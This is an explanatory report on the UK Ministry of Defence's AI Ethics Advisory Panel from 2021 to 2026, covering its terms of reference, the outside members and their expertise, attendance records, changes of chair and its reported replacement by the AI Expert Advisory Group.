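# The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel: its members and their expertise

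## What the panel was for and how its members were chosen

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel advised the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) on the ethics of using artificial intelligence. Its members were academics, industry figures, senior defence officials and one campaigner. It first met on 1 March 2021, and in 2026 another MOD body, the AI Expert Advisory Group, reportedly replaced it. The panel could question policy and suggest changes, but it could not make decisions. The MOD says on its web page about the panel that it sits outside the department's formal governance structures. Fifteen members attended the first meeting. Ten were outside members, a term used here for people who were neither MOD officials nor serving UK officers, even if they had other ties to defence.

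The panel came out of work on ethical principles for military AI, which the MOD drafted with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that worked on trustworthy uses of data and AI. According to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the partners consulted more than 100 people and sought views from critics of defence as well as insiders. They also ran workshops in which experts imagined how armed forces might come to use AI and how a government should respond. CDEI then settled on three pieces of work: the principles themselves, a panel to scrutinise the MOD's position, and putting the principles into practice across the department.

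A draft of the principles already existed when the panel met. The minutes of that meeting, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), show members going through it heading by heading. Three criticised a principle of "Humanity", which two thought unclear and too close to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Another comment was that the draft conflated responsibility and accountability, when moral responsibility ought to underpin accountability. In June 2022 the MOD published the final text in a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). "Humanity" had become "Human-Centricity", and "Accountability" had become "Responsibility". Both changes fit what members had said, though the minutes are not proof that the panel caused them.

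Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute and a member from the start, described the work in much the same way to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). The MOD gave the panel a draft and the panel gave feedback. Hers was often about particular words. She thought the MOD had taken the feedback very seriously.

The panel's remit was narrower than its name suggests. In Annex B of the policy statement, the Ministry of Defence wrote that the panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. Annex C sets out the UK's position on those weapons. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a member of the Lords committee, told Taddeo that this seemed to contradict the panel's stated job of advising on the "safe and responsible" use of AI. She disagreed, saying that the MOD had convened the panel to help with the principles,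 and that leaving autonomous weapons aside made room for other ethical problems that the weapons debate would otherwise have displaced. Her account is fair for the panel's first year but harder to reconcile with its written terms, which promise scrutiny across "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks".

Under those terms, the panel was to advise the MOD on three tasks: the ethical principles, a framework for implementing them, and governance processes to ensure ethical outcomes. *Military AI* (2023), a critical review by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, found little progress on the framework or the governance processes more than two years after the panel first met, and blamed the MOD rather than the panel. In 2024 the MOD issued detailed directives on dependable AI, as the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) notes. Drone Wars UK's deeper complaint was that a panel that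 can only advise leaves the people responsible for winning battles to decide what is ethical. Taddeo also wanted a body able to veto or review operations, but she thought it should be separate from this panel, which would remain advisory.

### The terms of reference

The Ministry of Defence's terms of reference run to about two pages, and the rule on joining takes up one sentence: "Membership will be by invitation only." The chair goes to the Permanent Secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant. Four more seats belong to whoever holds certain posts:

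- the Chief Scientific Adviser
- the Director General for Security Policy
- the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff (Military Strategy and Operations)
- the Director for Strategy

The MOD kept to this plan. All four office-holders attended the first meeting. Together with the chair, these official members made up a third of the panel. The terms did not set a number of outside members.

As chair, the Permanent Secretary was to convene the panel, guide its discussions and ultimately answer for the advice ministers received on AI ethics. By 2022 the chair had passed to the Second Permanent Secretary, the department's second most senior civil servant. Annex B describes the panel as an informal board advising him as the official responsible for AI ethics. Under both arrangements, the person whose policy the panel was examining also ran its meetings. Members could therefore put criticism directly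 to someone able to act on it, but outside members had no formal route to ministers except through that official.

The MOD asked panel members to give about two hours a quarter to meetings, with formal meetings at most once a quarter. It could also call extra meetings and ask for comments on drafts in between. Members were to receive papers at least 48 hours before a meeting. A busy professor or company director could easily agree to eight hours of meetings a year, but that is little time to scrutinise a department's whole approach to AI. In December 2025, some members told officials that the MOD could do more to make time for the panel by holding meetings more often, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

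The MOD wanted members who were well connected as well as expert. It expected them to share "contacts and networks in their respective communities" so that its project team could reach a wider range of people.

The terms are undated, but the file name gives 6 April 2020, and Drone Wars UK, which obtained the document through a freedom of information request, lists it under the same date. That is almost eleven months before the panel first met. If the date is right, the MOD had settled the chair, the official seats and the invitation rule near the beginning of its consultation. CDEI said in June 2022 that its partnership with the MOD had run for 18 months, which would mean the terms came before the partnership. But CDEI also said that the idea of a panel followed from the partners' initial research. Perhaps the 18 months was approximate, or perhaps someone typed 2020 for 2021. However, a date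 of April 2021 would put the terms after the panel's first two meetings, and they refer to a panel that the MOD "will convene". An early date therefore looks more likely, but the file name is not enough to confirm it.

### Two lists of fields

The terms call for experts in artificial intelligence, military ethics, the tech industry, human rights and defence. But in Annex B, published in 2022, the Ministry of Defence wrote that it had appointed panellists for their expertise in AI development, AI ethics, military ethics and international law.

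Military ethics is the only field that appears in the same words in both lists. Annex B divides artificial intelligence into building the technology and thinking about its ethics. It no longer lists the tech industry and defence as kinds of expertise, but it says members will come from defence, academia, industry and civil society.

The most important change is the removal of human rights and the addition of international law. The two overlap, because human rights law is a branch of international law, but a lawyer who works on armed conflict will mostly ask whether an attack respects the rules of war, while a human rights specialist starts with different questions. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who gave evidence alongside Taddeo, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a swarm of machines that kills nobody can still violate a range of rights if it immobilises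 people and automates surveillance. She also pointed out that military technology tends to end up with police forces. Someone chosen for knowledge of the law of war might raise those points, but would not be there to do so.

The ten outside members named in Annex B are the same ten who attended the first meeting, so the new list should not be read as a change of policy on whom to appoint. In the main text of the same policy statement, the MOD described them a third way, as experts in "computer science, AI ethics and military ethics", with no mention of law. This suggests that the MOD was summarising a group it already had. None of the three descriptions works as a set of criteria, because an outsider could not tell from any of them why one specialist in military ethics got a seat and another did not.

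### How the invitations were made

The founding documents contain very little on how the MOD chose the panel's ten members. They mention no open call, no shortlist and no selection criteria beyond the list of fields. They set no length of term and no procedure for removing a member, except that the Permanent Secretary could exclude someone over a conflict of interest. CDEI wrote that it had helped to create the panel, but did not say whether it had suggested members.

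At a hearing in April 2023, Lord Browne asked Taddeo what qualified a person for membership of the panel and what process she had gone through to join. She replied that she had not been involved in selecting the members, and that his were "very good questions, which the MoD should address". She did not say how the MOD had approached her, and the hearing moved on to other matters.

The MOD may have found members among the people it had already consulted. At the panel's first meeting, officials said they had consulted over 120 individuals from over 80 organisations in defence, academia, industry and civil society, so the department would have had little need to advertise. This is a guess, as no published record connects any member's invitation to the consultation.

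At the same meeting, panel member Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur who then chaired the government's AI Council, said the panel should involve more military voices and more end users, the people who would have to work with the systems. The general who held the Deputy Chief's seat answered that the MOD was still making policy and that end users should be more involved once the work turned to implementation. The MOD noted in 2022 that frontline personnel had a say in the wider consultation, but the panel's terms gave them no seat.

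### An open call for comparison

A later government panel sought its members differently, through an open call. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that leads the use of digital technology across government, set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel to advise on AI in public services. In its July notice, *DSIT Seeks AI Experts for New Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), GDS invited expressions of interest from anyone with suitable expertise and from people with unusual perspectives on how AI might affect workers and users. It planned for eight to twelve external members and an initial term of one year.

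The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* page lists an independent chair and 14 external members. The chair, Jeni Tennison, runs Connected by Data, an organisation outside government. The members include a policy lead from the Trades Union Congress, the founder of the parents' website Mumsnet, the head of Girlguiding and a member of a Home Office youth board. Ministers attend the meetings, so members can speak to them directly.

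The evidence is mixed on whether choosing members by invitation is quicker than an open call, which is the usual argument for it. *DSIT launches responsible AI panel to guide ethical use in government* (Government Transformation, 2025) reported that DSIT's open call would close on 18 August, with a first meeting planned for early October. That panel first met on 2 March 2026, some seven and a half months after the call went out. But if the MOD's terms date from April 2020, its own panel took even longer to go from written terms to a first meeting. Invitation did give the MOD a group that could start on a technical draft at its first meeting and return to it 25 days later.

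A better argument for invitation is that it lets a department approach particular people. Military AI is a small field, and someone who has spent years criticising weapons policy may not think to apply to advise a defence ministry, but might agree if asked. Taddeo defended the panel's mixed membership on similar grounds. She told the Lords committee that where legitimate interests conflict, a panel needs to represent all of them, provided they are balanced.

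Only the MOD could judge whether the panel was balanced. People unknown to the department and to those it consulted had no way to put themselves forward, so the panel was likely to lack the kinds of people missing from the MOD's contacts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the MOD passed over sharper critics or asked some who refused. Members had no fixed term, so there was no set point at which the MOD had to reconsider its choice or a member could expect renewal.

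An open call solves only part of this problem. GDS wrote from the start of "invited" external members, so officials there also made the final choice, and its list of members does not show which of them applied and which, if any, it approached. Having an independent chair is a separate matter, since the MOD could have invited an outsider to chair its panel and still chosen every other member privately. The GDS panel advises on public services, while the MOD's had to discuss unpublished defence policy, for which a department may reasonably want people it already trusts. The two methods can also pick the same person. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, was one of the MOD's original ten members and now sits on the GDS panel as well.

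## The outside members and what each knew

Five of the ten outside members worked at universities and three at companies. One ran a campaign group, and one was on exchange at the US Department of Defense. The MOD's lists give little more than each member's job title, and officials sometimes reused old titles. The MOD called Taddeo a professor of digital ethics and defence technologies in September 2023, but an associate professor again in December 2025. The minutes are a better guide to what members knew, because they record some of what members said and several members presented their own work.

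### Three ethicists

Mariarosaria Taddeo works on the ethics of digital technology in defence at the Oxford Internet Institute. She was also an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, in a post named after the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research agency. In April 2023 she presented a method for interpreting ethical principles, from research that Dstl had commissioned. According to the MOD, she started from the view that organisations had produced a huge number of AI principles, all too general to apply without guidance. She later presented a method for an ethics board with more power than the panel. Officials said such a board could consider how fully a use of AI must satisfy each ethical requirement, given the size of the risk (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, minutes for January 2024). By February 2025 she had published *The Ethics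 of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*.

Peter Lee is professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth. In January 2024 he told the panel about ATRACT, a three-year project at four universities to build a drone system that helps frontline medics decide which casualties need them most. The project concerns the first ten minutes after an injury. The team fills in an ethics checklist at regular intervals and discusses ethics at each stage of development. Lee therefore had first-hand knowledge of an engineering project. Members asked him how to stop medics from trusting the machine too much, and what humanitarian law requires when medics decide whom to treat first.

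David Whetham is professor of ethics and the military profession at King's College London. He gave evidence under that affiliation at a parliamentary group's session on military AI, recorded in APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025). He specialises in teaching ethics to military personnel. In September 2024 he told the panel about a set of military ethics playing cards, by then available in 12 languages and in a medical version, according to the Ministry of Defence (MOD). His team was making a similar tool for AI developers. By February 2025 he had a nearly finished version, which the MOD describes as a tree. The roots represent the values of the armed services, the leaves hold questions about applying the MOD's principles, and the fruit are case studies. What appears to be the finished tool is now online. According to its *Supporting Resources* page, it is meant to start discussion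 within teams that develop AI for the MOD.

### Law, policy and campaigning

Dapo Akande directed the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict when he joined the panel. He was the only outside member whose post was plainly a legal one. The January 2024 list from the Ministry of Defence (2024) no longer includes him.

Merel Ekelhof had led research on AI and autonomy at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. When the panel began, she was an exchange officer at the Joint AI Center, the office then responsible for bringing AI into the US military. By 2024 she was at its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. From October 2021 the Ministry of Defence noted that she attended in a personal capacity, so she did not speak for the Pentagon. She spoke about humanitarian law at the first meeting, but the ministry's lists mention no legal training, so it is safer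 to count her as a specialist in military AI policy than as a second lawyer.

Richard Moyes is managing director and co-founder of Article 36, a weapons campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. He often appealed to the Ministry of Defence's own interests. At the first meeting he said that more ethical AI should in many ways be more effective, so the ministry should not assume that lower standards bring military advantage. In July 2022, according to the ministry, he argued that leading on international norms could bring the UK geopolitical advantage and give industry more certainty.

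### AI research and industry

Gopal Ramchurn, of the University of Southampton, directed the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a national research programme, and now heads another, Responsible AI UK. The Government Digital Service lists his fields as including multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents or machines act alongside one another. He was the panel's only full-time academic from the technical side of AI.

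Nick Colosimo is an engineer at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a visiting professor at Cranfield University. By 2025 he was head of group science and technology at BAE. In a talk to the panel that February, he said that unlimited freedom for AI agents would create unlimited risk. He described engineering techniques for limiting that risk, such as safeguards that work independently of the AI, checks while the system is running, and bounds that the operator sets. He thought these would suit swarms of physical machines better than cyber operations.

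Darrell Jaya-Ratnam runs DIEM Analytics. The MOD does not say what the company does or what he trained in, so his remarks are the best evidence of his expertise, and they mostly concern how the armed forces adopt and test new technology. In April 2023 he said the military already had good processes for using new systems safely, but he asked whether the MOD's checks covered systems that met every safety requirement and could still be used unethically.

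Tabitha Goldstaub founded the technology company CognitionX and chaired the AI Council, a group of outside experts advising the government. The council had contributed to the National AI Strategy and advised on defence and national security, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. She therefore knew the technology industry and how the rest of government was approaching AI. The department announced in 2023 that council members' terms were ending, but the MOD still described her as the council's chair in September 2024. By then she was executive director of Innovate Cambridge.

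### How the members matched the fields the MOD wanted

The seven columns below combine the five fields the MOD named in the panel's terms of reference with the four in its 2022 policy statement. "Main" means a field was central to a member's post or known work, and "some" means the member had related experience. The MOD published no such grading, and a few entries are debatable.

| Member | AI development | AI ethics | Military ethics | International law | Human rights | Tech industry | Defence |
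|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taddeo | | main | some | | | | some |
| Lee | | some | main | | | | some |
| Whetham | | some | main | | | | some |
| Akande | | | some | main | some | | |
| Ekelhof | | some | | some | | | main |
| Ramchurn | main | some | | | | | |
| Colosimo | main | | | | | main | main |
| Jaya-Ratnam | some | | | | | main | some |
| Goldstaub | | | | | | main | |
| Moyes | | | | some | some | | |

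The panel relied on Akande for expertise in international law. MOD legal advisers attended several later meetings and could explain the law, but they worked for the department whose policy was under discussion. The panel relied mainly on Taddeo for AI ethics, though Lee, Whetham and Ramchurn all did related work. Ramchurn and Colosimo were the two people on the panel with technical expertise in AI, but only Ramchurn was outside the arms industry, since Colosimo worked for a company that sells weapons to the MOD.

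No outside member was listed as a human rights specialist, although the MOD had originally asked for one. Akande and Moyes came closest. Moyes has no "main" entry because neither list of fields included arms control or the protection of civilians. The MOD wanted someone from civil society but did not say what that person should know.

### Expertise at work on the draft principles

The minutes of the first meeting are the best record of members using their expertise, because officials put speakers' initials beside most of the remarks. The Ministry of Defence listed the points from the second meeting without saying who made them.

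Ramchurn began by asking whether "AI" should cover every automated system or only those that use machine learning. Chris Moore-Bick, the official who led the policy work, said the department used NATO's definition, under which AI is a system that carries out a task normally requiring human intelligence. Taddeo wanted to build on that definition because she thought the ethical problems begin when a system learns and develops beyond its makers' instructions. The definition that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022 keeps NATO's idea and adds Taddeo's emphasis on learning. It covers machines that do tasks "normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data".

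Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam thought the "Humanity" principle was too close to international humanitarian law, and Ekelhof wanted to avoid the law's language altogether. Akande saw no harm in the overlap, provided that it did not leave the MOD "held to lower standards" than the law alone would require. He worried that if an ethical principle resembled a legal rule but was less strict, people might follow the principle instead. The MOD wrote in the final text that its principles "do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations", which answers his concern, whether or not he prompted the wording.

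The draft's "Accountability" principle produced a longer discussion. Taddeo objected to conflating accountability with responsibility, and Jaya-Ratnam added that defence already distinguished between the two. Moyes wanted to separate accountability from control, and Ekelhof agreed that each deserved its own principle. She also doubted that control meant much outside weapons, because so many other tools already run automatically. The final principle, renamed "Responsibility", still covers control and accountability together.

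Colosimo approached ethics as an engineer would approach reliability. He asked the MOD to say what chance of failure it would accept, given how severe the failure would be and how much it needed the system. Without such a threshold, a project team can't use a principle of reliability to decide when to stop. The published text requires systems to perform "within acceptable performance parameters" and calls for performance thresholds throughout a system's life, but the MOD did not say what level would be acceptable or how to work it out. The ethics board that Taddeo later proposed would have dealt with much the same question.

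Moyes thought the draft's idea of harm was too narrow. Officials had asked members whether it focused too much on harms specific to AI and neglected the wider harms of military action. The MOD's final principle mentions privacy, environmental effects and unintended military harm, but it addresses harms "beyond those already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks", and so leaves out the civilian deaths that the law of war tolerates. If Moyes had those deaths in mind, the MOD accepted only part of his point.

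The minutes don't fully show what each member said. Whetham attended, but no remark carries his initials, though some remarks have no initials and may be his. The Ministry of Defence blacked out four remarks by outside members in full in the copy it released. Colosimo made two of them and Jaya-Ratnam one, so more is missing from the industry members than from the academics.

The ten were well qualified to discuss the principles, but their careers and remarks don't show that they influenced the final wording. Several phrases fit what they said, but the MOD had also consulted many other people. Members also had little time. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) reports Taddeo's remark that, in a discussion of an hour and a half, a room full of well-prepared experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues.

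### Gaps, and the guests who filled some of them

One gap, which Goldstaub had pointed out, was the shortage of military voices and end users. The general who answered her preferred to wait until implementation. Jaya-Ratnam thought that the technology had to exist before soldiers could use it, though he wanted the MOD to have a mature view from the start. But there was a good reason to consult users earlier, because the final principles require them to understand their systems, and people who would have to act on a machine's output under pressure could have said what kind of understanding was realistic.

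The MOD later brought in people closer to the work. In September 2023 officials reported on workshops with three project teams, which were working on surveillance, command and control, and predicting how service personnel might redeploy. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), the minutes for May of that year, records the Army AI Centre and the Submarine Delivery Agency describing how they were applying the MOD's directives. These were mostly people who develop AI or oversee its use, and the minutes do not identify any of the visitors as a frontline operator.

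Having only one civil-society member was a more lasting problem. Moyes knew weapons policy well, but the panel had nobody to speak for groups concerned with surveillance, policing or the rights of service personnel. He missed the May 2024 meeting, so no civil-society member was there when the panel discussed human control of nuclear weapons and how to buy AI quickly for urgent operations. An outside campaigner would probably have had something to say about both.

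The panel also lacked a specialist in AI safety, the field that studies how to stop capable AI systems from causing harm their makers did not intend, for example by pursuing the wrong goal. The MOD's policy statement mostly used "safety" in the older sense of preventing accidents and complying with regulations, and it gave that job to other officials and the MOD's own safety regulator. This may explain why nobody asked the panel about AI safety policy. The panel could still have used the expertise, since the MOD listed unpredictable behaviour and unintended consequences among the main challenges of adopting AI. Colosimo and Ramchurn knew about making autonomous systems dependable, which overlaps with AI safety. At the first meeting, though, Taddeo urged members to avoid "sci-fi concerns" and keep to practical problems, and the chair agreed. The minutes do not record which concerns she meant.

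Someone who may have had such expertise attended a meeting in July 2022, on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre studies threats that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. Officials blacked out the person's name, listed them as "also attending" beside an MOD policy lead, and attributed no remarks to them. This is not enough evidence to say that the secondee advised the panel.

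Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, contributed far more in February 2025. He spoke about AI agents, which take actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions, and about what happens when several of them cooperate or negotiate. He listed risks including inaccurate output, hacking and built-in bias. Steven Meers of Dstl then talked about how agents could affect defence, including the loss of human skills and use by adversaries.

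In the discussion that followed, a member or guest came close to a central problem in AI safety, observing that people are usually poor at describing what they want, while an AI system needs a clear goal to produce good results. Others warned that each added agent adds ways to fail, and that people need training in how to disagree with a machine. The panel could therefore discuss such problems without a specialist member when the MOD put them on the agenda, but this discussion came almost four years after the first meeting. In December 2025 members themselves asked the MOD to cover agentic AI in its updated policy, and to recognise developments that point towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

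The MOD left expertise unused by keeping the panel out of its policy on autonomous weapons up to June 2022. Ekelhof had led UN research on autonomy, Moyes campaigned on weapons and Akande worked on the law of armed conflict. The subject still came up in October 2021, and after a discussion that is partly redacted in the record, the MOD agreed to review what its forthcoming policy paper would include about such weapons. After the paper came out, one member told officials that the UK's position was too cautious to be world-leading. In September 2024 Lee suggested a future session on public views of autonomous weapons and human dignity.

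Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke to the panel on a related subject in December 2025. He discussed decision support systems, which process information to help people choose targets but do not attack anything themselves. If such a system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, he said, harm follows only when a person believes the mistake and acts on it, so the main safeguard is whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output. The discussion also covered how systems used long before a targeting decision can influence it without anyone noticing, and how the demands of the technology might marginalise human judgement over the years. Several members already knew the subject well, so his talk added to existing expertise.

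The MOD's plans for the panel's successor address some of these gaps. In June 2026 it promised an AI Expert Advisory Group of "technical, frontier, ethical and operational delivery experts", according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. "Frontier" usually refers to the most advanced AI models, and experts in operational delivery might be closer to the end users Goldstaub wanted. The announcement does not mention lawyers or civil society. Drone Wars UK comments in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that the MOD seems to prefer experts to ethics, but that goes too far because the announcement includes ethical experts.

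## Attendance and changes of membership, 2021 to 2026

The panel met eleven times between 1 March 2021 and 3 December 2025, with an average of seven outside members at each meeting. Most of the outside members attended throughout this period, while the officials they advised changed repeatedly.

### Who came

The table counts members as present if the minutes list them as attendees. A dagger (†) marks a meeting whose minutes do not list absentees.

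| Outside member | Meetings attended | Meetings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mariarosaria Taddeo | 11 of 11 | none |
| Peter Lee | 11 of 11 | none |
| Nick Colosimo | 10 of 11 | September 2024† |
| Darrell Jaya-Ratnam | 10 of 11 | January 2024 |
| Richard Moyes | 9 of 11 | January and May 2024 |
| David Whetham | 8 of 11 | 26 March 2021, May 2024, December 2025† |
| Merel Ekelhof | 8 of 11 | April 2023, September 2023†, May 2024 |
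| Gopal Ramchurn | 6 of 11 | July 2022, April 2023, January 2024, September 2024†, December 2025† |
| Tabitha Goldstaub | 2 of 11 | all except 1 March 2021 and September 2024 |
| Dapo Akande | 2 of the 4 at which the MOD listed him | October 2021, July 2022 |

Drone Wars UK, usually a critic of the MOD's work on AI, wrote in August 2023 that the members seemed to have "a keen appetite for their work". Most members' attendance supports this, as seven of the ten came to at least eight meetings.

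Some fields were much better represented at meetings than others. Two ethicists, Taddeo and Peter Lee, attended every meeting. Akande, the panel's main expert in international law, came to both meetings in March 2021 and to none of the nine that followed. Neither of the panel's two technical specialists, Ramchurn and Colosimo, is listed as attending the September 2024 meeting. At that meeting Dstl presented a toolkit for assessing the ethical risks of AI projects. A project team would score its own risks first and bring in experts if the score was medium or higher. According to the Ministry of Defence, the discussion covered how the department would get the expertise it needed.

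Turnout was lowest in January and May 2024, when only five outsiders came. In January, officials set out ideas for the panel's future, such as giving members more case studies to review and letting them advise on the work of the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry of Defence unit that helps the armed forces adopt AI. The ministry recorded that panel members (Taddeo, Peter Lee, Whetham, Colosimo and Ekelhof) agreed this would be useful. Moyes, the only member from civil society, was absent.

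Attendance is a poor measure of influence. Members could also comment in writing, and in October 2021 officials reported minor changes to the wording of the principles after written responses from the panel. Someone who missed a meeting may therefore still have affected the text, and someone listed as present may have said little. By late 2024 the minutes mostly listed points from the discussion without naming speakers, and they attribute no remark to Goldstaub at the second of her two meetings.

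### When a missing name means a departure

The minutes for September 2023, September 2024, February 2025 and December 2025 list only the people who attended, and absent members have returned several times. Ekelhof is missing from the September 2023 minutes but was back in January 2024. Colosimo is missing from the September 2024 minutes but gave a talk at the next meeting. Goldstaub missed seven meetings in a row, then attended the ninth. The absence of Whetham, Ramchurn and Goldstaub in December 2025 is therefore not evidence that any of them had left.

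The evidence that Akande left is much stronger. He sent apologies in July 2022. The April 2023 minutes list three outside members as absent, but he is neither among them nor among the attendees, and he is not on the January 2024 membership list. He therefore probably left between July 2022 and April 2023, but the minutes give no reason. In the April 2023 minutes, officials blacked out a short note after Goldstaub's name that may have explained her absence.

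### The lists of 2022 and 2024

The MOD named the members in its June 2022 policy statement and again in a list current as of January 2024. Both lists have 15 names, with ten outsiders and five officials in the first and nine outsiders and six officials in the second.

Akande was no longer a member, and no outsider had replaced him. The additional official was Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, Deputy Commander of Strategic Command, which ran capabilities shared by the Army, Navy and Air Force. He had already attended in April 2023. The terms of reference had given a seat to the Director for Strategy, but the Ministry of Defence now listed Alison Stevenson, the Director General for Delivery and Strategy, who was a grade higher.

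Adding one general hardly changed the panel, but adding no outsiders left it without a specialist in international law, one of the four fields for which the MOD said it had appointed people. The later minutes show no new outside member either. Michael Wooldridge and Alexander Blanchard spoke in 2025 as guests. As far as the records show, the MOD appointed no new outside members after March 2021, even though AI changed a great deal over those years.

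The 2024 list also shows a smaller role for CDEI, which had helped to create the panel. CDEI officials attended the first three meetings. By January 2024 CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and the MOD listed its representatives as attending only "as required". Nobody from the unit appears in the minutes after September 2023, so the panel had lost its regular contact with AI officials elsewhere in government.

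### Six chairs in eleven meetings

| Meeting | Chair | Outsiders present | Time since last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Stephen Lovegrove, Permanent Secretary | 10 | |
| 26 March 2021 | Dominic Wilson, Director General for Security Policy (acting) | 8 | 25 days |
| 7 October 2021 | Laurence Lee, Second Permanent Secretary | 8 | 6 months |
| 5 July 2022 | Laurence Lee | 7 | 9 months |
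| 19 April 2023 | Damian Parmenter, Director General for Delivery and Strategy | 6 | 9½ months |
| 15 September 2023 | Paul Lincoln, Second Permanent Secretary | 7 | 5 months |
| 25 January 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 5 | 4 months |
| 24 May 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 5 | 4 months |
| 26 September 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 7 | 4 months |
| 19 February 2025 | Paul Lincoln | 8 | 5 months |
| 3 December 2025 | Tim Dafforn, Chief Scientific Adviser (standing in) | 6 | 9½ months |

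Lovegrove told members at the first meeting that he would soon leave to become National Security Adviser, but hoped to continue taking part as an observer. He does not appear in any later minutes. Wilson chaired once, and in October 2021 Laurence Lee introduced himself as the MOD's new overall lead for AI ethics policy. Parmenter also chaired at most one meeting. Lincoln, who followed, was the only person to chair the panel for a long period. The May 2024 minutes do not list him as an attendee, but they record that the Second Permanent Secretary opened the meeting, and Lincoln held that post both before and after.

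The changes of chair may have slowed the follow-up to the July 2022 meeting. Members discussed there what the panel should do now that the principles had been published, and most wanted it to remain a "community of expertise". The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022) lists two tasks for officials for the next meeting: a paper on putting the principles into practice, and options for the panel's future role. Officials brought a draft paper on implementation to the April 2023 meeting, but the panel's future was not on the agenda until January 2024, eighteen months after members had first discussed it. The chair had changed twice by then.

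The other seats held by officials changed hands just as often. The January 2024 list included none of the five officials who sat on the panel at its first meeting, but nine of the ten outsiders.

Some officials with seats on the panel rarely attended. Lieutenant General Doug Chalmers attended the first meeting as Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff, but no holder of that post is listed as attending any of the next ten. His successor, Roly Walker, was still on the January 2024 list but had never attended, although major generals took his place in April 2023 and January 2024. Angela McLean, the Chief Scientific Adviser, attended the first four meetings. No holder of her post attended again until Dafforn took the chair more than three years later, and the post was vacant in May 2024.

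At the last three meetings, the chair was the only attendee who held one of the six official posts on the January 2024 list. Other officials came instead, many of them closer to the practical work. In February 2025, for example, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) invited as observers some of its Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee the responsible use of AI in each defence organisation. This change made sense once the MOD had moved from writing principles to applying them, but it gave outsiders less contact with the department's most senior policymakers.

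Chris Moore-Bick attended all eleven meetings as a supporting official, not a member. Only Taddeo and Peter Lee attended as many, so he was probably the main source of continuity on the MOD's side.

### Long gaps between meetings

At the first meeting, officials said the panel would meet often to begin with and then quarterly. The panel never met four times in a calendar year. Quarterly meetings from March 2021 to December 2025 would have totalled about twenty, almost twice the actual number.

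The panel often met later than planned. In March 2021 the Ministry of Defence set the third meeting for 5 July, but the panel next met in October. Officials then promised a meeting early in 2022, but the panel did not meet until July. The panel met most regularly under Lincoln, every four or five months.

The panel's longest gaps between meetings came at awkward times. In October 2021 the Ministry of Defence told members that it intended to publish its policy on responsible AI later that month. It did not publish the policy until June 2022, and the panel did not meet in those eight months. Officials may have consulted members informally, but the panel had no meeting at which to debate the final text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the next long gap.

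The third gap, in 2025, covered a reorganisation of the MOD and the publication of the Strategic Defence Review, the government's plan for the armed forces. When the panel met that December, six months after the review was published, members called the review a missed opportunity, saying it did not sufficiently recognise the MOD's responsibility for shaping law and norms on military AI. They also asked for the panel to meet more often, and the secretariat agreed to draw up a plan for regular meetings.

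### Titles that went out of date

The Ministry of Defence was slow to update members' affiliations. The clearest example is Goldstaub's entry. In May 2024 the ministry added her newer job but left her outdated title as chair of the AI Council beside it, evidently without checking the whole entry.

The July 2022 minutes list two people as chair of the AI Council. Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, attended, and Goldstaub sent apologies. Jennings may have come in her place, but the minutes do not describe him as a substitute. He is on neither membership list and attended no other meeting, so there is little reason to count him as an eleventh outside member.

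Ekelhof's entry was also out of date. The January 2024 list gave her employer as the US Joint AI Center, while the minutes for May named its successor. The change probably affected her employer's name more than her work. Goldstaub's old title was more misleading because it suggested that the panel still had a link to the council.

### The panel's reported replacement

In December 2025 nothing public suggested that the panel was about to end. Moore-Bick told members that its work remained highly relevant, and officials were planning further meetings. But the Ministry of Defence had not decided who would chair it after the reorganisation. Dafforn was covering for the Director General for Transformation, which suggests that responsibility for the panel had already moved away from the Second Permanent Secretary.

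Six months later, in June 2026, the government announced the AI Expert Advisory Group. In an undated post that appears to be from autumn 2026, Drone Wars UK reported that the MOD had replaced the ethics panel with this group. Drone Wars UK linked the change to the creation of Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development), a £100 million effort to speed up the military's adoption of AI, which ministers exempted from some standard financial and procedural controls. The post gave no date or reason for the replacement. It also named no members of the new group, so it is unclear whether any of the panel's outside members joined.

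The timing makes the report plausible. Officials had told the panel in December that they wanted to refresh the MOD's approach to AI, and the panel had no settled chair. Either of these, or the wish for speed that Drone Wars UK emphasises, could have prompted the change, but this evidence does not establish the MOD's reason.

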